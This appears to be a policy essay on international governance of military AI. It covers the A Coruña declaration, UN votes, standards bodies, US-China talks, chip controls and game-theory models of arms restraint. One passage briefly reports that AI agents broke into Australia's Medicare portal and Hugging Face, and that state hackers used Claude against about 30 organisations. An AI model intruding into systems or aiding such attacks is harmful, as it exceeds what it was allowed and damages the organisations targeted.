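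At the third summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration on 5 February 2026, and the United States and China did not, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The main signatories were Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The declaration has 20 principles. It affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourages clear chains of command and asks governments to share information on their oversight "where consistent with national security". It also covers risk assessment, testing and training.

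Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without legal force. This suggests that more specific commitments attract fewer signatures. However, delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements of any kind, so the drop from about 60 signatories to 35 can't be attributed to the extra detail alone. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves. Ukraine's signature is slight evidence that a country at war will accept some principles, although these restrict it very little.

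The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit and revised it in November 2023. Governments that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. Much of the text restates Pentagon policy, so it was easy for Washington to offer and its rivals had little reason to sign. The declaration has no secretariat or reporting duty, and a government that ignored it would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

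A newer coalition aims instead to keep sensitive AI technology from outsiders. In November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration on protecting such technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Such an agreement is easier to reach because it doesn't ask its members to give up any use of their own.

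### AI at the United Nations

More governments take part at the UN, and they line up differently from one question to the next. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia both voted against it, along with Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare points out that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. China neither opposed nor abstained. The resolution asks for little. It urges states to keep working on the opportunities and risks, and it set up three days of talks in 2026, with a summary for the Assembly that autumn.

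At a Security Council debate in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and opposed handing responsibility to international organisations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and said that resisting them helped "some major powers" try to preserve their superiority through monopoly, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Because both countries have a veto, a binding resolution on AI is out of reach for now.

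The Assembly used to agree more on civilian AI. In 2024 it adopted one American-led resolution and one Chinese-led resolution by consensus, and China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American one (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*). By November 2026 states were divided, and the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42. The higher figure is more plausible because it brings the total to 183, the number of states that voted on a text about sand and dust storms at the same session.

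Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored Russia's draft, and Brazil, China, India and Mexico voted for it. India had signed the San Francisco declaration only days before. The opponents included the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway and Switzerland. Their objections had little to do with safety limits. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before discussions there had begun, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural. The draft leaves out military uses, so it will restrict no weapon even if the full Assembly adopts it in December. The vote mostly shows how little trust is left in texts that Russia writes.

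The UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel is to assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its members for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that the American delegate considered the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate, and that US allies in Europe and Asia still voted in favor.

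The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its main themes were access to computing power and skills, human rights, and the protection of children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will try to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel can make rules, and both deal only with civilian AI. The panel's findings on loss of control could still be useful if governments that distrust each other's laboratories accept them.

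Another Assembly decision offers a better model for military AI. In 2025, states voted 170 to 2 to create a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The experts will serve in a personal capacity and meet for four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029. They should seek consensus, but if they fail, each may add their own view to the report, so a single objector can't block it. An equivalent group for AI could test inspection methods for years before any treaty existed. The nuclear-armed states couldn't veto the work, though they might refuse to send their best people.

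### Standards bodies and the IAEA

Agreement is easier to reach in technical standards bodies than in diplomacy. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its electrical counterpart, run a joint committee on AI in which both the American and the Chinese national standards bodies vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 40 participating members voted and no one else did, blocking a text would take 11 negative votes, so no single country could block it alone.

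ISO and IEC committees can settle technical details that a treaty can't easily contain. The IEC's general standard for safety equipment, IEC 61508, sorts systems by how often they may fail when needed. Its third level covers those that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands, so engineers in Shanghai and Ohio who claim that level mean the same range of reliability. A 2024 ISO and IEC report on AI and functional safety starts to connect such methods to machine learning. Committees can also revise a standard in a few years, without asking parliaments to ratify it again.

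International technical standards, like the IAEA's safety standards, are voluntary but gain force through contracts and law. Buyers write them into contracts, and World Trade Organization rules tell governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The European Union planned to let companies show compliance with much of its AI Act by following European standards, but the standards were late, which was one of the reasons it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Some standards also cover less than they seem to. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, lets an auditor certify that a company has a sound procedure for managing its AI, but not that any particular model is safe.

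Little of this applies to weapons. Armies have their own standards, such as the American MIL-STD-882 on system safety, and NATO members write common ones by consensus. Trade rules make exceptions for national security, and no commercial auditor will see how a drone recognises its targets. Committees of engineers also have no mandate to decide what an army may do. They could agree on a way to measure how often software mistakes a bus for a tank. Governments would then decide what error rate is tolerable, or whether software should choose targets at all. An agreed test would still help the CCW's negotiators if they return to the question of reliability.

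The IAEA combines diplomatic authority with technical detail. Its staff and national experts draft safety standards, all its member states can comment, and a 35-member Board of Governors approves the most important ones, by majority vote if necessary, so no country has a veto. The agency can also apply its standards directly to projects that it assists, which matters most for countries building their first reactor. However, a new standard usually takes several years, and an AI model may be obsolete in one. The standards also cover only peaceful uses, so they don't apply to submarine reactors or the software that warns of a missile attack.

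## Competition between the United States and China

A common objection in Washington to international limits on AI is that they would give China the lead by slowing American companies or armed forces. This objection depends on the premises that China is close behind, that it would sign an agreement and then ignore it, and that nobody would detect the violations in time. Evidence from 2026 supports some of these premises better than others, and some limits would disadvantage the United States so little that it hardly matters whether the premises are true.

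### The size of the lead

After the Shenzhen summit, Donald Trump told Fox News, "We're leading in AI by a lot" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Independent estimates suggest a narrower lead. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared models on a combined index of test scores and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That estimate is now almost a year old, and test scores measure general ability, not the systems either army has in service.

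A seven-month American lead would survive some limits but not others. If a rule made American companies test each model for two extra months before release while they kept training the next one, every release would come two months later and the lead would shrink once, to five months. A rule that halved the pace of American progress would eliminate the lead in 14 months if China kept its current pace.

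If American AI progress slowed, Chinese progress might slow too, because Chinese companies may rely heavily on American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But if the lead is as large as he claims, the United States could do a good deal of testing without losing it.

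Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a different reason for staying ahead. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence. The first claim is wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal and the Hugging Face platform in 2026, and Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The second claim is more plausible, because defenders need models at least as good as the attackers'. But it supports giving good models to the people who protect networks, and has little bearing on whether a weapon needs a human operator.

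### Chip controls

Washington tries to keep its lead mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the company's top products. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, where he thinks it is "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. Trump said he would sell China only "older chips" and wouldn't mind selling none, but conceded that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ.

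Chinese companies can also train models by renting computing power in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict this remote access and tighten scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent had earlier criticized the Commerce Department for leaving Megaspeed International off a trade blacklist. The company has ties to a businesswoman whom the US government is investigating for possible chip smuggling.

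China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. Beijing could retaliate strongly by resuming its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these materials for some chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that the ban's suspension was due to expire in late November.

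Chip controls could both help and hurt an AI agreement. They give Washington something to trade and limit the number of advanced chips in China. But they also push China to design and make its own chips, which Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records would not cover, so inspectors would have less evidence to work with. The controls also make it harder for Beijing to believe that an American proposal to limit training is about safety.

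### Would China comply?

China regulates its AI companies more tightly than the US federal government does. Since August 2023, companies have had to file generative AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment if the services are offered to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. Companies have done so for several hundred services. They have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks.

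These rules are mostly about what a chatbot tells its users, especially on politics, and the 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Still, they are evidence that Beijing can make its companies obey, as a treaty would require. They don't show that it would let foreigners check compliance or hold its own army to a similar standard. According to War on the Rocks, China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's security as well as to international security. The party therefore has a selfish reason to keep AI systems under control, which is a more reliable motive than goodwill towards the United States.

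China has a mixed record on arms control and security agreements.

| Commitment | What followed |
|---|---|
| Limits on missile exports, promised in 1992 | The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 over transfers of missile technology to Pakistan |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | China joined and reportedly stopped making the laser it had been selling |
| Nuclear test ban, signed in 1996 | No acknowledged test since; the United States alleges a secret one in 2020, which China denies |
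| No hacking to steal trade secrets, 2015 | Intrusions fell, but American officials accused China in 2018 of breaking the promise |

The United States made the allegation about nuclear testing in February 2026. The organisation in Vienna that monitors the test ban treaty said its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test, but that it couldn't determine their cause from the data. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty either.

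The 2015 agreement on hacking between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping is the closest precedent for AI, because hacking is also easy to hide. The security company FireEye counted about 60 intrusions a month by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than five by May 2016. But the decline began before the agreement, and the United States had threatened sanctions shortly before it, so the agreement itself may not have caused much of the decline.

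China seems to have kept promises that required little sacrifice and to have stretched those where a breach was profitable and deniable. The United States should therefore be wary of any promise by China about secret training runs. The National Institute for Public Policy goes further and claims that China "intends to cheat", which would rule out agreements of any kind.

### Two games

Whether restraint makes sense also depends on how much a government would gain by breaking an agreement. In a simple model, each government either holds back or races, and each outcome has a score. If both hold back, each scores 4, and if both race, each scores 2. A government that holds back while its rival races scores 0. The score for a government that races while its rival holds back differs between two versions of the model.

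| A government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 5 | 2 |
| Race, second game | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A government that holds back scores 4*p* on average. In the first game, a government that races scores 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

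In the second game, racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, and holding back scores 4*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. This version is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each government wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, so hotlines, exchanges of information and a history of kept promises can change what it does, which they can't do in the first game.

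The premise about cheating matters most in the first game. Let *d* be the chance that a government notices its rival's cheating in time to start racing too, in which case both score 2. A government that races against a restrained rival then scores 5 − 3*d* on average, and one that holds back against a racing rival scores 2*d*. The table shows how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back for restraint to give the higher average score.

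| Chance of noticing in time | Chance of rival's restraint needed, first game |
|---|---|
| One third or less | Restraint never pays |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 11% |

An inspection system that works half the time is therefore enough to give the first game the same two-thirds threshold as the second, but inspectors must be quick. Satellites might well spot a site with 100,000 chips during a four-month training run, but nobody would spot software that an army loads onto its drones the night before a battle.

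### Which game fits which limit

Keeping machines out of nuclear launch decisions is the second game, or an easier one. A government that lets software launch its missiles gains little advantage and risks starting a war by mistake. The restrained side also keeps all its weapons, so a score of 0 for holding back alone is too low. If that outcome scores 2, holding back never does worse than racing, whatever the rival chooses. The exception would be a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wanted retaliation to be automatic, as Soviet planners apparently did. Countries with small arsenals have more reason for this fear than those with large ones.

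Battlefield weapons are closer to the first game. In a war over Taiwan, each side would try to jam the other's radio links, which would give autonomous drones a large advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command for similar reasons. But neither government would benefit if an uncrewed patrol boat opened fire without orders in peacetime, so a rule for peacetime encounters near Taiwan would be an example of the second game.

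Frontier training is the hardest to classify because the score for racing alone depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its system. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" describes the first game. But if racing alone scores 5 when the winner keeps control and 0 when it doesn't, a 20% chance of losing control lowers the average score to 4, the same as mutual restraint. A 40% chance lowers it to 3, as in the second game. If mutual racing carries the same 40% risk, the confidence each country needs in the other's restraint falls from 67% to about 55%. American and Chinese leaders could therefore agree on every fact about each other and still disagree about training because they judge the danger differently.

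The scores also assume that the two governments are equals. A freeze on training would leave China behind, perhaps permanently. If Beijing gave that outcome a 2.5 instead of a 4, it would prefer to race even in the second game, because racing alone scores 3. One-sided restraint has a better result in the race model described earlier than in either game, but in that model both teams suffer equally from a disaster and the scores don't depend on who is ahead.

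### Why 600 warheads make China wary

The same inequality affects nuclear talks. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is so much smaller, according to The Korea Times. A freeze would lock in a disadvantage of more than eight to one. Halving all three arsenals would leave China with 300 warheads and the others with more than 2,500 each. An equal ceiling of 1,000 would suit China, but the other two would have to give up at least four fifths of their warheads.

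A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 90% of either side's warheads, leaving China with 60 and the United States with 500. If treaty declarations helped the attacker find more warheads and raised the losses to 98%, China would have 12 left and the United States 100. Missile defences that stopped ten warheads would then leave China with two. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the same declaration is a small risk for the United States and a very large one for China.

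American officials reply that China is expanding its arsenal quickly. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which will weaken China's argument that the two arsenals are unequal. For now, that argument limits which AI rules Beijing might accept. Xi could promise with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans will decide on nuclear use because the promise doesn't require China to reduce its arsenal or reveal where its weapons are. China would object to a rule that required it to describe its warning systems for the same reason it objects to a warhead count.

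Trump said his aim for the Shenzhen meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin was denuclearisation, but their declaration contained no arms reductions, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026).

### What each government says it wants

The Trump administration rejects international rule-making on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it has "some bad elements" that need watching. The administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

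Trump was warmer about a deal with Xi alone. He told reporters on 20 November that AI "may be too super", and so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". These remarks are consistent with his opposition to global rules if he objects to being bound by other countries, but they leave open what limits he would accept. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

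China presents itself as the champion of global AI rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for equal rights for all countries to develop AI and a greater role for the United Nations. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' development, an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal mainly concerned sharing technology with developing countries and coordinating rules and standards, and it would not limit any country's weapons.

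China does not want to slow down either. In its latest five-year plan, the government calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to the brakes that a driver must trust before pressing the accelerator. On this view, safety rules allow a country to go faster. American companies make a similar argument for testing. Ding's argument is incompatible with a freeze that would keep China in second place.

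### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to implement the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). He didn't explain what the consensus was.

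The first formal talks took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Before Xi's visit that month, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials there proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

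Trade officials have therefore run the talks so far, which is unusual for a subject that includes weapons. This arrangement provides a working structure and regular meetings. But the officials discussing AI safety also handle tariffs and chips, so a dispute over one subject can delay the others. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

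At the end of the September visit, the two governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round in November, and open the incident channel (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese announcement used "artificial intelligence", although Trump says Xi likes his term. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later the November round was still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No separate session appears to have been reported by early December.

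Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent gave three versions of their military understanding. One covers any military decision, and another covers only major military actions. The third is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is the narrowest because it covers only the start of an operation, so a commander could comply by giving one order and leaving the rest to machines.

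Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His reported remarks on AI didn't mention military decisions. The only agreement in the article is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

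Neither side's written statements include the military understanding, and TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment. Outsiders can't tell which. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is better evidence of agreement because both governments published it.

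Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". That is true of his narrowest version of it, since neither president wants a machine that starts a war by itself, but not of the broadest version, which would affect the drones that both armies are racing to build. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If both governments published even one sentence on military AI in Miami, it would be clear which version they agreed on, or whether they agreed at all.

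### When rivals have agreed limits

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, and they still agreed on several limits. The clearest parallel to China's position today is from 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two defended sites.

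By then the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range land-based missiles, so a limit would no longer keep it behind. Each side could also count the other's missile silos and large radars by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors, and the treaty forbade interference with this monitoring. Neither condition holds well for frontier AI training, because China is still behind and only the largest data centres are easy to see from above.

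Shared fear also produced other agreements. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 followed a series of collisions and near misses between American and Soviet warships. It bars each navy from simulating attacks on the other's ships by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. It worked without inspectors because a captain can tell when another ship is aiming a gun at his. Neither navy had to give up any ships, and the agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

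Similar rules have worked less well with China. Washington and Beijing agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. One explanation is that China objects to American patrols near its coast and wants them to feel dangerous, so it has little reason to follow rules that make them safer. Beijing might similarly prefer that American commanders remain unsure how its autonomous ships would behave near Taiwan.

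Nuclear launch meets most of the conditions for an agreement. Both governments fear an accidental war, neither gains much from automating the decision, and a promise not to automate it doesn't depend on who has more warheads. Neither can check whether the other is complying, but this matters less when cheating brings little benefit. The two governments don't yet share the same fear about battlefield weapons. Liao expects that AI mistakes will cost lives repeatedly until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The Cold War record partly supports that prediction, although a leader could also respond to a catastrophe by automating faster.

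### Whose obstacle is it?

The argument that China would not comply assumes that the United States would otherwise be ready to agree. Chinese diplomats dispute this, and they have some evidence. The United States voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI and against appointing the Assembly's scientific panel, and China opposed neither. The United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within that deal's main limits. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating, and partly because China had never been bound by it. The Pentagon also excluded Anthropic after the company tried to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons.

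The global rules China supports have done little to constrain it so far. The resolutions it backs are not binding, and its definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon would not restrict its own arsenal. It abstained on the resolution about AI in nuclear command and, like the United States, declined to endorse the declaration on military AI in A Coruña. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, eight months after the first round of talks.

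The United States is the larger obstacle to rules that a UN body would write or oversee, while China is the larger obstacle to anything that requires counting warheads or opening military sites, though the Pentagon is also unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. A global treaty with inspections would face both objections, which a bilateral promise about nuclear launch decisions avoids.

China also has to consider how long an American promise will last. The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and his successor will have no signed agreement to uphold.
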